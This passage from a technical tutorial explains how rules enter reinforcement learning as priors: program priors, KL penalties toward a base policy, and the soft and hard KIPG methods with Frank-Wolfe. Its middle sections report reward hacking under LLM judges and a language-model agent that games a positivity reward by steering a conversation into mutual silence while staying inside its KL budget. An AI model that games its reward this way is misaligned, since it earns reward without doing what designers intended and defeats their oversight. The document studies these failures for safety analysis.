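| The cell directly below it is empty | ½ · ½ · ¼ · ½ · 0.99 · ½ · ¼ | 1 in 259 |
| The cell two below it is empty | ½ · ½ · ¼ · ½ · 0.0099 · ½ · ¼ | 1 in 25,859 |

A policy's prior probability is proportional to the product of the probabilities of all its programs, so each added condition lowers the prior, and a complicated condition lowers it more than a simple one.

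The preference for short programs is a soft rule, because the likelihood can outweigh it. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the expert's moves. If the policy permits k moves, including the expert's, that probability is 1/k. Suppose a short policy always permits two clicks, and adding the second condition in the table would leave only the correct one. Each demonstrated move is then twice as probable under the longer policy. After eight moves the likelihood ratio is 256, almost enough to offset the prior factor of 259, and the ninth move puts the longer policy ahead.

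There are far too many policies to score, so Silver and colleagues approximate the posterior with a weighted mixture of 25. Their program lists the conditions in order of prior probability, simplest first. It labels each demonstrated move as a positive example and every other move available in the same state as a negative one, although a few of those would have been equally good. A standard decision-tree learner looks for a combination of the conditions listed so far that separates the two groups. Each path through the tree that ends in "yes" becomes a group of conditions joined by "and". The program scores the resulting policy by multiplying its prior by its likelihood, and adds it to the mixture if it scores higher than the weakest of the 25. In play, the agent takes the action with the highest average probability under the mixture.

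With this shortcut, the program found a winning policy for Nim, a game in which players take matchsticks from two piles, after listing fewer than 100 conditions, in about one second on a laptop. A search through complete policies had more than 13.5 billion candidates to consider and had not found a winning one after six hours.

The researchers tested the method on six games, each with nine test layouts that differed from the demonstrations in size and arrangement. Five or fewer well-chosen demonstrations were enough to win every test layout in all six games. Convolutional neural networks, a type common in image recognition, needed between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations for Nim and between 500 and 5,000 for a chess-like game where the goal is checkmate. The next table shows the results of replacing parts of the method when using 11 demonstrations.

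| Game | Full method | Uniform prior | Neural network using the same conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Checkmate Tactic | 100% | 44% | 67% |
| Chase | 100% | 78% | 0% |
| Stop the Fall | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reach for the Star | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Fence In | 100% | 100% | 67% |

*Share of test layouts won.*

The prior made a difference in only two games. Restricting policies to logical formulas seems to have mattered more, since the neural network had access to 10,000 of the same conditions but won everywhere only in Nim.

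If the expert makes a single mistake, the correct policy gives that move probability zero and is ruled out, just as if its prior were zero. In a test with deliberate mistakes in 20% of the moves, the program found no policy that fitted the demonstrations within its search limit. Silver and colleagues fixed this by assuming that the expert acts at random with a small probability ε, which keeps the likelihood above zero. A tiny ε worked well even though the true error rate was 20%. With a large ε, the program treated too many good moves as mistakes and chose policies that were too simple.

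To add a hard rule to this scheme, a designer can reject any formula that permits a forbidden action. But if h is 0 for every action in some state, the policy chooses uniformly among all of them, including the forbidden ones, so the designer would also have to name a permitted default action for such states. Silver and colleagues did not test designer rules like this. In their experiments, the prior knowledge consisted of the choice of conditions and the grammar's probabilities.

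Writing a good grammar takes work, and a recent alternative is to take the prior from a language model. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) does this for programs that a learner has to identify from input-output examples. Its algorithm chooses which input to ask about next. The number of informative questions it needs grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the prior probability of the correct program. A poor prior therefore requires more questions, and it can also lead to the wrong answer, because the algorithm is sure to return the correct program, or a close equivalent, only if no rival group of equivalent programs has a higher prior probability. On a programming benchmark, the algorithm raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over the language model alone.

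### A base policy as the prior

Nobody can list the policies that a large neural network might represent. Deep learning usually replaces the distribution over policies with a single base policy π₀, often a network trained to imitate people. The agent then maximises

E[R(x)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here x is the policy's output, such as an action, a text or a sequence of actions, and R(x) is its reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the outputs of π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as π favours outputs that are rare under π₀. The weight β sets how much reward justifies such a departure.

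The best possible policy for this objective has an exact form:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for R(x) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this is Bayes' rule with π₀ as the prior, exp(R/β) as the likelihood and π\* as the posterior. Training a network on the objective approximates that posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same result for complete sequences of an agent's steps. The prior is now a distribution over outputs rather than over policies, but the arithmetic of odds carries over. As *GARDO* (2025) writes it, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities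 under π\* is their ratio under π₀ multiplied by the exponential of their difference in reward divided by β.

Suppose the base policy breaks a rule in 0.1% of cases, and breaking it earns 7β more reward than following it. The prior odds of a violation are 1 to 999. Multiplying by e⁷ (about 1,097) gives odds of 1,097 to 999, so the best policy breaks the rule about 52% of the time.

| Reward advantage of violating | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate one in a million | Base rate zero |
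|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 3.5β | 3.2% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 7β | 52% | 0.11% | 0% |
| 10β | 96% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 14β | 99.9% | 55% | 0% |

*Violation rate of the best policy under the KL penalty.*

Even with a base policy a thousand times less likely to break the rule, the chance of a violation is about even once the advantage doubles. Only a base rate of exactly zero prevents violations whatever the reward, because any departure from it makes the KL divergence infinite. Neural policies with a softmax do not assign any action a probability of exactly zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, a 2025 paper, treats nonzero probabilities as a benefit and proves that if the base policy gives every action some probability, so does the optimal policy. This keeps the policy varied, but it also means that the KL penalty never completely rules out a forbidden action.

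Korbak and colleagues also give a version for hard rules. If a chatbot must never swear, the target becomes π₀(x) · b(x) / Z, where b(x) is 0 for texts that contain a swear word and 1 for all others. (The paper swaps the 0 and the 1, but its explanation makes the intention clear.) This target is the base policy conditioned on the rule, which is the idea behind the later logic shields. They stress that choosing the target is a separate problem from getting a network to match it.

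Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the soft and hard versions are related when the reward is 1 for obeying the rule and 0 for breaking it. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the conditioned base policy, but some violations remain at every positive β. If half of the base policy's outputs obey the rule and β is 0.1, about one output in 22,000 still breaks it. The β needed to reach 90% compliance depends on how often the base policy already complies. It is about 0.45 for a base rate of 50% and about 0.23 for a base rate of 10%.

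A small β causes a further problem when the network cannot represent the conditioned policy. In Dymetman's toy example, a model writes sequences of three symbols, and the rule is that the first must equal the last. The model's last symbol depends only on the middle one, so it cannot apply the rule directly. With β at 0.1, the model followed the rule almost perfectly, but only by putting 97% of its probability on one of the nine permitted sequences and losing nearly all of the base policy's variety.

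### When the base policy does not constrain

The penalty is only as good as the base policy, which is usually just an imitation of people the designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the imitation and still be far from the people. In the example above, suppose the base policy imitates an official who never breaks the rule. If it breaks the rule 0.1% of the time, it is an excellent imitation, and the official's divergence from it is only 0.001 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The policy with a violation rate of 52% is 2.9 nats from the imitation, and one that breaks the rule every time is 6.9 nats away, but both are infinitely far from the official because they do something the official never does.

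Cohen and colleagues prove that more demonstrations help surprisingly little in new situations. Their idealised Bayesian imitator assigns every computable policy a prior that halves with each extra bit of program length. The first flood during a pandemic would be a new situation. For every program that imitates the official, another behaves identically until the flood and then does whatever maximises reward. Both programs predict all the data before the flood equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

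If the instructions for switching take 20 bits, programs that switch keep about a millionth of the total weight. An agent that waits for the flood and then switches therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about 14 nats over its whole lifetime. Further demonstrations do not reduce this figure as long as some simple event has not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

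No computer can run this mathematically ideal imitator, so the researchers also looked for the effect in a language model, Mixtral, which served as the base policy. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral also wrote the student's part. The researchers limited the total KL divergence per conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything. An empty reply counts as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Once the silence had set in, Mixtral predicted more of it, so continuing it added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the agent also moved toward silence, but with less success. Another language model, comparing pairs of transcripts, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85%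 of the time.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about one in 22,000 under the base policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They also found that longer conversations did not dilute the effect, so it depends on the total divergence rather than the amount per word. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out, but it does not test their further claim that the policies with the highest reward are themselves simple.

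Later experiments also show that a larger penalty is not a reliable fix. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a language model to score well with another model acting as judge, using penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. At every weight, a stronger judge found similar reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns reward without doing what the designers wanted. *ARMOR* (2026) traces part of the problem to the direction of the KL divergence. The penalty is high for producing outputs that are rare under the base policy but not for abandoning good ones, so a policy can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the base policy already contains them. The penalty can also do harm. In one setting of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training alone was making an exploit rarer, but raising β to 0.3 pulled the policy back to the base model's behaviour,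 and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The size of the errors in the reward matters as well. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if extreme overestimates are common enough, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base policy. If large errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty leads to real improvement. Large errors appeared to be rare enough in the reward models they measured, though they warn that this may not hold for future models.

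A base policy can also constrain too much, which is the practical counterpart of a mistaken zero in the prior. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested a base policy whose average action was fairly good, while reducing the policy's variance. As the variance approached zero, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded, and learning became unstable or stopped.

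Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of models that are plausible given the demonstrations and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. If the true demonstrator is in the set, which holds with high probability for a suitable setting, any policy within a given KL limit of the cautious imitator is also within that limit of the demonstrator. The imitator then gives probability zero to any action the demonstrator would never take, which restores the zero guarantee without anyone writing the rule down. Requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and the proposal was not tested. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies similar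 caution to the reward instead. Its reward model is designed to avoid overestimating unfamiliar outputs, and in its experiments, policies trained on that model did not need a KL penalty.

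## A rule as a prior on action scores: the soft method of 2021

The priors described so far give a probability to each whole policy or to each output of a base policy. In the soft version of KIPG, Roy and colleagues instead put the prior on the score of one action in one state. This suits a designer who has no opinion about most policies but is sure that locking down an open shop should score low. The prior becomes an extra term in the functional gradient, similar to the advice term of Odom and colleagues, but it also has a target.

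### From a rule to an update

When all of a rule's conditions hold in state s, the action's score ψ(s,a) receives a prior distribution centred on the rule's target score ω, which is −1 for the rule about open shops. Roy and colleagues use a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at the target and falls off exponentially on both sides:

p(ψ) = exp(−|ψ − ω| / b) / 2b

The number b sets the width of the prior. Roy and colleagues set b to 1, which puts half of the prior probability within 0.69 of the target.

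Bayes' rule combines this prior with the data D, the recorded states and actions. After taking logarithms, it reads

log P(ψ|D) = log P(D|ψ) + log P(ψ) + constant

The constant does not depend on ψ, so it drops out of the gradient. For a single recorded decision, the likelihood P(D|ψ) is a softmax probability, so the derivative of its logarithm is again I − π, with I equal to 1 for the action taken and 0 for any other. The log prior is −|ψ − ω| − log 2. Its derivative is −sign(ψ − ω), which is −1 when the score is above the target, +1 when it is below and 0 at the target itself. Adding the two derivatives gives the update for one rule:

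I − π − sign(ψ − ω)

The printed equation has a misplaced bracket. It closes the bracket of P(D|ψ) after the sign term, so the rule appears to change the score inside the probability. The bracket should close straight after ψ, as it does in the paper's next formula, which covers several rules:

I − π − Σᵢ αᵢ · sign(ψ − ωᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the weight of rule i, which Roy and colleagues describe as the designer's confidence in the rule. It also determines the width of the prior, because the log-density of a Laplace distribution of width b has the gradient −sign(ψ − ω)/b. A weight of 0.5 therefore gives a prior twice as wide as a weight of 1.

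In the example city, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and lockdown has a probability of 66.5%. If the agent has just locked down the shop, the data term is 1 − 0.665 = 0.335. A rule with weight 1 and target −1 subtracts 1, so the total is −0.665 and lockdown's score should fall. If the agent did something else, the total is −1.665.

Summing over rules assumes that the rules are independent evidence. If two experts write the same guideline in different words, it counts twice. Three agreeing rules with weight 0.4 each have the same effect as one rule with weight 1.2.

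### A constant pull or a growing one

The Laplace prior pulls the score toward the target equally hard at any distance, while a Gaussian prior pulls harder the further away the score is. This is because the Gaussian's log is −(ψ − ω)²/2σ², whose derivative is −(ψ − ω)/σ². The table compares the two priors for a target of −1 and a variance σ² of 1.

| Current score | Laplace pull | Gaussian pull |
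|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1 | −10 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 |
| −0.9 | −1 | −0.1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | +1 | +2 |

The last row shows that, under either prior, a rule meant to discourage lockdowns raises the lockdown score once that score drops below −1. A designer who wants the score to be as low as possible has to choose a target that it will never reach.

The choice of prior also determines how much the value of ω matters. Suppose the agent's only choice is whether to lock down, with a single score ψ and π = 1/(1 + exp(−ψ)), and 90% of the recorded decisions are lockdowns. With a weight of 0.5 and a target ω of −1, the Laplace prior lowers the probability of a lockdown to 40%, and the Gaussian prior lowers it to 47%. Moving the target to −10 lowers the Gaussian result to 0.03% but leaves the Laplace result unchanged, because the score under the Laplace prior had not reached −1.

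*Knowledge Infused Policy Gradients with Upper Confidence Bound for Relational Bandits*, the sequel on bandits (one-step decision problems), offers both priors and uses the Laplace one in its experiments, on the grounds that people find it hard to put a number on a preference. With a distant target and a Laplace prior, the expert only has to say whether an action is good or bad.

Laplace and Gaussian priors also differ in how they combine rules that disagree. Suppose two rules of equal weight have targets of −1 and +1. Laplace pulls cancel everywhere between the targets and add up outside them, so the rules pull the score into that range without favouring any point in it. Gaussian pulls cancel only at the midpoint, 0. If three rules of equal weight have targets of −1, −1 and 5, the Laplace priors pull the score towards the median, −1, and the Gaussian priors pull it towards the mean, 1.

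### Theorem 1 and the older formula

With every target out of reach, each rule contributes a fixed push of +α or −α. Theorem 1 of Roy and colleagues uses this to connect their method to the one from 2015. It sets each target to +K or −K, where K is the number of functions added to the score during learning, and gives all rules the same weight α. The update then becomes

I − π + α(n_t − n_f)

which is the formula of Odom and colleagues with λ = α. As before, n_t counts the rules in favour of the action and n_f those against it.

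Roy and colleagues left out the proof for lack of space, but the idea is simple. If the score ψ always stays between −K and K, then sign(ψ − K) is always −1 and sign(ψ + K) is always +1, so each favourable rule adds α and each unfavourable one subtracts it. However, K may be too small. In one round, the data can add almost 1 to the score and every favourable rule can add α, so the score may exceed K after K rounds. A more distant target repairs the theorem. The sequel uses ±K² and compares it with the action's probability instead of its score. The sign cannot change because a probability never exceeds 1.

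The older formula is thus a special case of KIPG, which adds two things. One is a separate weight for each rule, which lets the designer give one rule precedence over another. If a health agency's rule has weight 2 and a shopkeeper's contrary rule has weight 1, the agency's rule prevails with a net push of 1. *Human-Guided Learning for Probabilistic Logic Models* had used a more limited version in 2018, with one weight for all favourable rules and another for all unfavourable ones, to trade false positives against false negatives.

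The other addition is the finite target, which the theorem does not cover. Yet the paper's example has a target of −1, which a score can easily pass.

### How soft a rule is

As in the older formula, a rule with a weight of 1 or more outweighs the data at every example, because I − π lies strictly between −1 and 1. In KIPG, the rule outweighs the data only until the score reaches its target. The sign then changes, and the score hovers around the target, moving by amounts that depend on the step size.

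With a smaller weight, the policy settles at a compromise, as it did in the driving example. In the example with a single lockdown score, if lockdowns make up a share q of the recorded decisions and the rule opposes them, the policy settles at π = q − α, which is 0.4 for q = 0.9 and α = 0.5.

| Rule weight α | 90% lockdowns in the data | 60% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 35% | 5% |
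| 0.5 | 40% | 10% | falls to target |
| 0.75 | 15% | falls to target | falls to target |
| 1 | falls to target | falls to target | falls to target |

*Probability at which the lockdown settles under a rule against it, if the target is low enough not to interfere.*

To win, a rule therefore only needs a weight at least equal to the share of examples that contradict it, not a weight of 1.

These figures do not depend on the amount of data, whereas under Bayes' rule they would. With N recorded decisions in the same kind of state, a true posterior contains N likelihood terms but only one prior. Its gradient is N(q − π) − α, which is zero at π = q − α/N. For the 40% case, that would be 85% after ten decisions and 89.5% after a hundred. KIPG adds the rule to the update for every example, so the prior's weight grows in proportion to the data, as if its width b shrank to 1/(αN). A thousand examples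 therefore have no more influence than ten in the same proportions, and accumulating more of them will not correct a mistaken rule.

The calculation also assumes a fixed set of recorded decisions. If an agent instead learns from its own behaviour, it locks down in a share π of its decisions by definition, so the average of I − π is exactly zero. Any positive weight, however small, then eventually moves the score to its target, and only reward can prevent this.

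### A target for one score

With a softmax over several actions, the policy can match the rule's target score for one action and still not follow the rule, because the prior applies only to that action's score, while probabilities depend on the differences between scores.

Suppose the policy chooses between lockdown and testing, each with its own score, and 90% of the fixed data are lockdowns. The rule gives lockdown a target score of −1 with a weight of 1. The lockdown score falls to −1 and stays there. Because only 10% of the examples are testing, training on the data keeps lowering the testing score until it reaches −3.2. Lockdown then has a probability of 90%, just as it would without the rule. No other pair of scores does better on the combined objective, because the lockdown score is on target, which makes the penalty zero, and the policy matches the proportions in the data.

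If the target is too far away to reach, the two scores fall together. For α = 0.5, the lockdown then settles at 65% instead of the 40% in the table.

Odom and colleagues' rules partly avoid this because each names both a preferred and an avoided label. A rule that pushes lockdown down and testing up with equal weight brings back the 40%. In KIPG, the designer can get the same effect with a second rule that favours testing, or can instead give every action a target. With a weight of 1 and targets of −1 for lockdown and 0 for testing, the data cannot move either score from its target, so lockdown keeps a probability of 27%.

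### What the return does to the rule

So far the update has left out reward. To include it, Roy and colleagues use the policy gradient, which needs the derivative of π, not of log π. They write the derivative of π as π times the derivative of log π, and multiply by Q. In place of the derivative of log π they then put the new bracket, rule included. The value that the next function has to fit is

π · [I − π − α · sign(ψ − ω)] · Q

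Roy and colleagues' formula for the hard method contains the same product, as does the algorithm in the sequel, with reward in place of Q. They do not discuss how the product affects the rule. In the formula, the rule contributes −α · π · Q · sign(ψ − ω), so its strength depends on how common the action is and how much reward it has earned.

| Avoided action, above its target, α = 1 | π | Q | Rule's push |
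|---|---|---|---|
| Common, positive return | 66.5% | +4 | −2.66 |
| Rare, positive return | 1% | +4 | −0.04 |
| Common, zero return | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Common, negative return | 66.5% | −4 | +2.66 |

The fading in the second row does little harm to a rule against an action, because such a rule matters less once the action is rare. It is a bigger problem for a rule in favour of an action, which has the weakest effect when it would be most useful, when the agent hardly ever tries the action. Kersting and Driessens mention a correction that would remove the fading. They divide the gradient by π because common actions already appear more often in the data when a program updates only the action it took.

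Dividing by π does not help with the other two rows. In the example city, the reward is minus the number of deaths, so Q is never positive and every rule either shifts the policy in the wrong direction or has no effect. Lockdown has a Q of −4, so after a lockdown the product without the rule is 0.665 × 0.335 × (−4) = −0.89. With the rule against lockdowns, it is 0.665 × (−0.665) × (−4) = +1.77, so the rule makes lockdowns more likely. Roy and colleagues report that rules helped in their simulator. Perhaps their returns were mostly positive, or their code differs from the formula.

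Adding a constant to every Q leaves the exact policy gradient unchanged, but here it changes the strength of the rules and can change their direction. Subtracting the average value V from Q, a common way to steady policy gradients, would not help either, because the factor would then be negative for every worse-than-average action, and a rule against such an action would raise its score.

The sequel deals with one of these cases. Its rewards are 0 or 1, and it adds 1 to each so that the gradient does not vanish when the reward is 0. The rule then still pushes scores in the right direction, but oddly, the score of an action the rule says to avoid drops twice as fast after a success as after a failure. The algorithm updates only the chosen action, so for such an action the bracket is 1 − π − 1 = −π. At a probability of 50%, the value to fit is −0.25 if the action earned nothing and −0.5 if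 it earned a reward.

The same happens in KIPG whenever Q is positive and α is at least 1. The bracket for an avoided action is negative above the target, so multiplying it by a higher return only makes the product more negative. No reward can outweigh the rule, so the rule is not really soft.

A standard maximum-a-posteriori objective, which looks for the single most probable setting of the scores, would avoid these problems by adding the log prior to the expected reward. The rule then stays outside the product:

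reward gradient − α · sign(ψ − ω)

Other methods that combine a prior with reward have this additive form. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same posterior as the KL penalty, in which the log prior and the scaled reward are added. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) trains a policy to choose which of several models should answer a query. Its gradient has one term weighted by reward and a separate term for the prior, so a zero or negative reward for a model does not affect the prior term.

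In the example city, reward alone pushes the lockdown score up by 0.40. With the rule outside the product, a weight of 0.25 leaves a net push of +0.15 and a weight of 1 leaves −0.60, so either reward or the rule can now outweigh the other, depending on the weight. The units of reward also matter, as they do with the policy priors of Wingate and colleagues. If the reward counts deaths in tens, its push shrinks to 0.04 and even the rule with weight 0.25 outweighs it. Setting a target for only one score also remains a problem, because the agent can still leave the lockdown score at −1 and lower all the others.

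### What is Bayesian about it

The update is best understood as a penalty with a probabilistic interpretation. Maximising the log posterior under a Laplace prior is the same as maximising the log-likelihood minus α times the distance from the target. This interpretation explains where the sign term comes from and lets a designer substitute a prior of a different shape. The posterior cannot literally replace the softmax as the policy, as Roy and colleagues say it does, because a posterior over scores is a density over numbers and need not add up to 1 over actions. In the sequel's algorithm, the agent still picks its actions from the ordinary probabilities, and the prior enters only through the gradient.

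KIPG keeps a single number for each score instead of a full posterior, so it has no record of how certain that number is. A score of −0.4 means the same thing after ten examples as after ten thousand. The sequel adds a separate uncertainty bonus, which it divides by the number of rounds so that the bonus shrinks as evidence comes in. A full posterior would have provided a measure of uncertainty without a separate term.

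*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) gives a fuller treatment by defining a posterior over deterministic policies, each of which prescribes one action in every state. The probability of an action is the total posterior probability of the policies that prescribe it. If policies with 30% of the posterior prescribe locking down the shop, the agent locks it down 30% of the time. This randomness reflects uncertainty about which policy is best, whereas the randomness in KIPG comes from the softmax and does not measure that uncertainty.

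A designer can also put the prior on the actions and leave the scores unchanged. *Bayesian Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Prior Knowledge Rules* (Titsias and Nikoloutsopoulos, 2018) multiplies exp(βQ) by a factor f(a) that is large for actions the rules favour and small for others, then rescales the products to sum to 1. In this paper, β multiplies Q, so a larger β weakens the rule. With β = 1, the example city locks down 72% of the time without a rule and 11% of the time if f is 0.05 for lockdowns and 1 for everything else. Adding a constant to every Q does not change the probabilities, and Q can be negative.

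The rules in the 2021 paper were for mazes. One forbade repeating a move that had left the agent where it was, and another forbade undoing the previous move. The agent learned from experience which moves these were and gave them a factor of zero, which made the rules hard constraints. The rules sped up learning considerably. *SoftPipe* (2025), a method for automating data preparation, also multiplies a prior over actions by a likelihood, to replace rigid constraints with advice that other evidence can outweigh.

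The soft method of 2021 thus makes the agent tend to follow the rule, but puts no bound on violations. This tendency depends on returns being positive and the other scores not changing. Even if both conditions hold and the lockdown score reaches its target of −1, the agent still has a 9% chance each week of locking down the open shop. Over a year of weekly decisions, it would do so between four and five times on average, and the chance that it would never do so is less than 1%.

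## A rule as a constraint on each update: the hard method of 2021

In the soft method, reward and data can keep a score away from its target. In the hard method, Roy and colleagues fix the score at its target wherever the rule's conditions hold, so reward determines only the remaining scores. The method comes from constrained optimisation, where the Frank-Wolfe method improves a function step by step within a set of permitted points. The hard method preserves a score that is already on target, but an action with a fixed score can still be likely. In the example city, the hard rule against lockdowns makes lockdowns more common.

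### The Frank-Wolfe method

Suppose a city has 2 million to spend on testing and hospital beds. It would like to spend 2 million on testing and 1 million on beds, which is more than it has. If x and y are the two amounts in millions, it can look for the smallest value of

f(x,y) = (x − 2)² + (y − 1)²

with neither amount negative and x + y at most 2. The permitted points form a triangle with corners (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2). The best of them is (1.5, 0.5), where f is 0.5.

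An ordinary gradient step goes downhill and may leave the triangle. A common remedy is to move back to the nearest permitted point after each step, but finding that point can be expensive when the constraints are complicated. In 1956 Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe proposed a method, also known as the conditional gradient method, that never leaves the permitted set. Each round has three steps:

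1. Calculate the gradient of f at the current point.
2. Replace f by its linear approximation, and find the permitted point v where that approximation is lowest. In a triangle, some corner is always among the lowest points.
3. Move a fraction γ of the way there, to (1 − γ) times the current point plus γ times v.

Here γ is a step size, not the discount factor. *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* (Pokutta, 2023) uses the standard choice γ = 2/(t+2), where t counts rounds from zero. The city's budget starts at (0,0) and then moves as follows.

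| Round t | Gradient | Best corner | γ | New point | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−4, −2) | (2, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0, −2) | (0, 2) | 2/3 | (0.67, 1.33) | 1.89 |
| 2 | (−2.67, 0.67) | (2, 0) | 1/2 | (1.33, 0.67) | 0.56 |
| 3 | (−1.33, −0.67) | (2, 0) | 2/5 | (1.6, 0.4) | 0.52 |

The second round makes f worse, because the step size is fixed in advance and overshoots. After four rounds the error is only 0.02.

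Every point in the table is permitted because the triangle is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Each new point lies on the line between the current point and a corner. This holds for any f, as long as the starting point is permitted and γ is between 0 and 1.

The guarantee about speed requires more assumptions. The function f must be convex and smooth, and the permitted set must be convex and compact (closed and bounded). Pokutta proves that the error after t rounds is then at most 2LD²/(t+2), where L bounds how fast the gradient of f can change and D is the greatest distance between two permitted points. In the example, L is 2 and D² is 8, so the bound after four rounds is 5.3, far above the actual error.

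### The same method for functions

*Functional Frank-Wolfe Boosting for General Loss Functions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015), the source Roy and colleagues cite, replaces the point with a function F, a weighted sum of simple models, to keep boosting from overfitting. Overfitting can happen when the program keeps adding models. Each simple model h has outputs between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights may add up to at most C. The feasible set is all functions F that meet these limits.

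As in gradient boosting, the program first calculates how each prediction should change. It then solves the linear subproblem, which is to find the simple model whose outputs agree best with those changes, in the sense of the largest sum of products. Searching the simple models is enough, because a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the feasible set, and the corners are simple models with weight C or −C. If the outputs are only −1 or 1, this is an ordinary classification problem with weighted examples. If they are real numbers, the program can fit a model by least squares and rescale it. With h now denoting the rescaled model, the update is

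F ← (1 − γ)F + γh

Like ordinary boosting, this update adds a new model, but it also multiplies every old weight by 1 − γ. If the old weights added up to at most C, the new total is at most (1 − γ)C + γC = C, so F stays in the feasible set. Each simple model's output stays within its own limit for every input, so F's output stays between −C and C even for inputs that were not in the training data.

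Wang and colleagues prove that the training loss approaches the best value in the feasible set at a rate of 1/t. The proof assumes that the loss is convex with bounded curvature and that the program solves each subproblem exactly or with a small enough error. Wider limits slow the guaranteed convergence. Raising C from 5 to 10 multiplies their curvature constant by 4 for the logistic loss and by about 594 for the exponential loss used in the boosting algorithm AdaBoost.

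### KIPG's conditional functional gradient

Roy and colleagues apply this scheme to the scores of a policy. After each stage of boosting, the program has a score ψ(s,a) for every recorded state and action. It then solves a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

minimise Σ ψ(s,a) · [π(s,a) · (I − π(s,a)) · Q(s,a)], subject to ψ(s,a) = ωᵢ wherever the conditions of rule i hold

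The sum runs over the recorded data, and the square bracket is the functional gradient under the current policy. For the rule about open shops, the constraint sets the lockdown score to −1 in every recorded state where the shop is open. If ψ\* is the solution, the program averages it with the current scores:

ψ ← (1 − γ)ψ + γψ\*

Roy and colleagues choose γ by trial and reduce it as learning progresses.

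The programme needs two corrections before anyone can use it. The first is to replace "minimise" with "maximise", because the bracketed term is the direction in which expected reward rises. Frank-Wolfe is usually stated for minimising a loss, which may explain the error.

The second correction limits the scores that no rule covers. The printed constraints leave these scores free, so a linear objective can grow without bound and have no finite solution. *Conditional gradient methods on unbounded feasible regions* (Díaz Millán, Lu and Ugon, 2026) handles this problem by restricting the linear subproblem to a compact set that contains every point at least as good as the starting point. For a convex loss, this restores the usual 1/t rate. Softmax scores have no such compact set, because adding any constant to all the scores in a state without a rule leaves the reward unchanged. The designer therefore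 has to choose limits, such as −5 and 5, by judgement.

Limits on the parameters exclude the exact optimum. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) explains that a softmax policy becomes deterministic only as its parameters go to infinity. The effect is small in practice. With three actions and limits of ±5, the best action can still have a probability of 99.99%.

### One update in the example city

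With these corrections, the solution is easy to find by hand. Each term of the objective contains only one score, so the programme splits into a separate problem for each score. A score covered by a rule equals ω. Any other score equals its upper limit if its gradient is positive and its lower limit if its gradient is negative.

In the example city, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the exact gradients (with a common factor left out) are +0.40 for lockdown, −0.10 for testing and −0.31 for doing nothing. The rule sets the lockdown score to −1. The gradients for the other two actions are negative, so their scores go to −5. The table uses fixed Q-values and γ = 0.1.

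| | Lockdown score | Testing score | Score for doing nothing | Probability of lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Solution ψ\* | −1 | −5 | −5 | 96.5% |
| After one update | 1.7 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 72.3% |
| After ten updates | 0.05 | −2.9 | −3.3 | 91.8% |

The lockdown score falls towards its target as intended, but the other two scores fall faster. Lockdowns earn more reward, and since training cannot raise the lockdown score in the programme, it lowers the other scores instead. The soft method has the same weakness when a rule gives a target to only one action.

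The printed minimum fails differently. It first raises the scores of testing and doing nothing, which makes lockdowns rarer. Once lockdowns are rare, the gradient for testing turns positive, and the minimum sends the testing score to −5. The agent ends up choosing the worst of the three actions, doing nothing, in 99.7% of decisions.

### Combining a hard rule with a soft one

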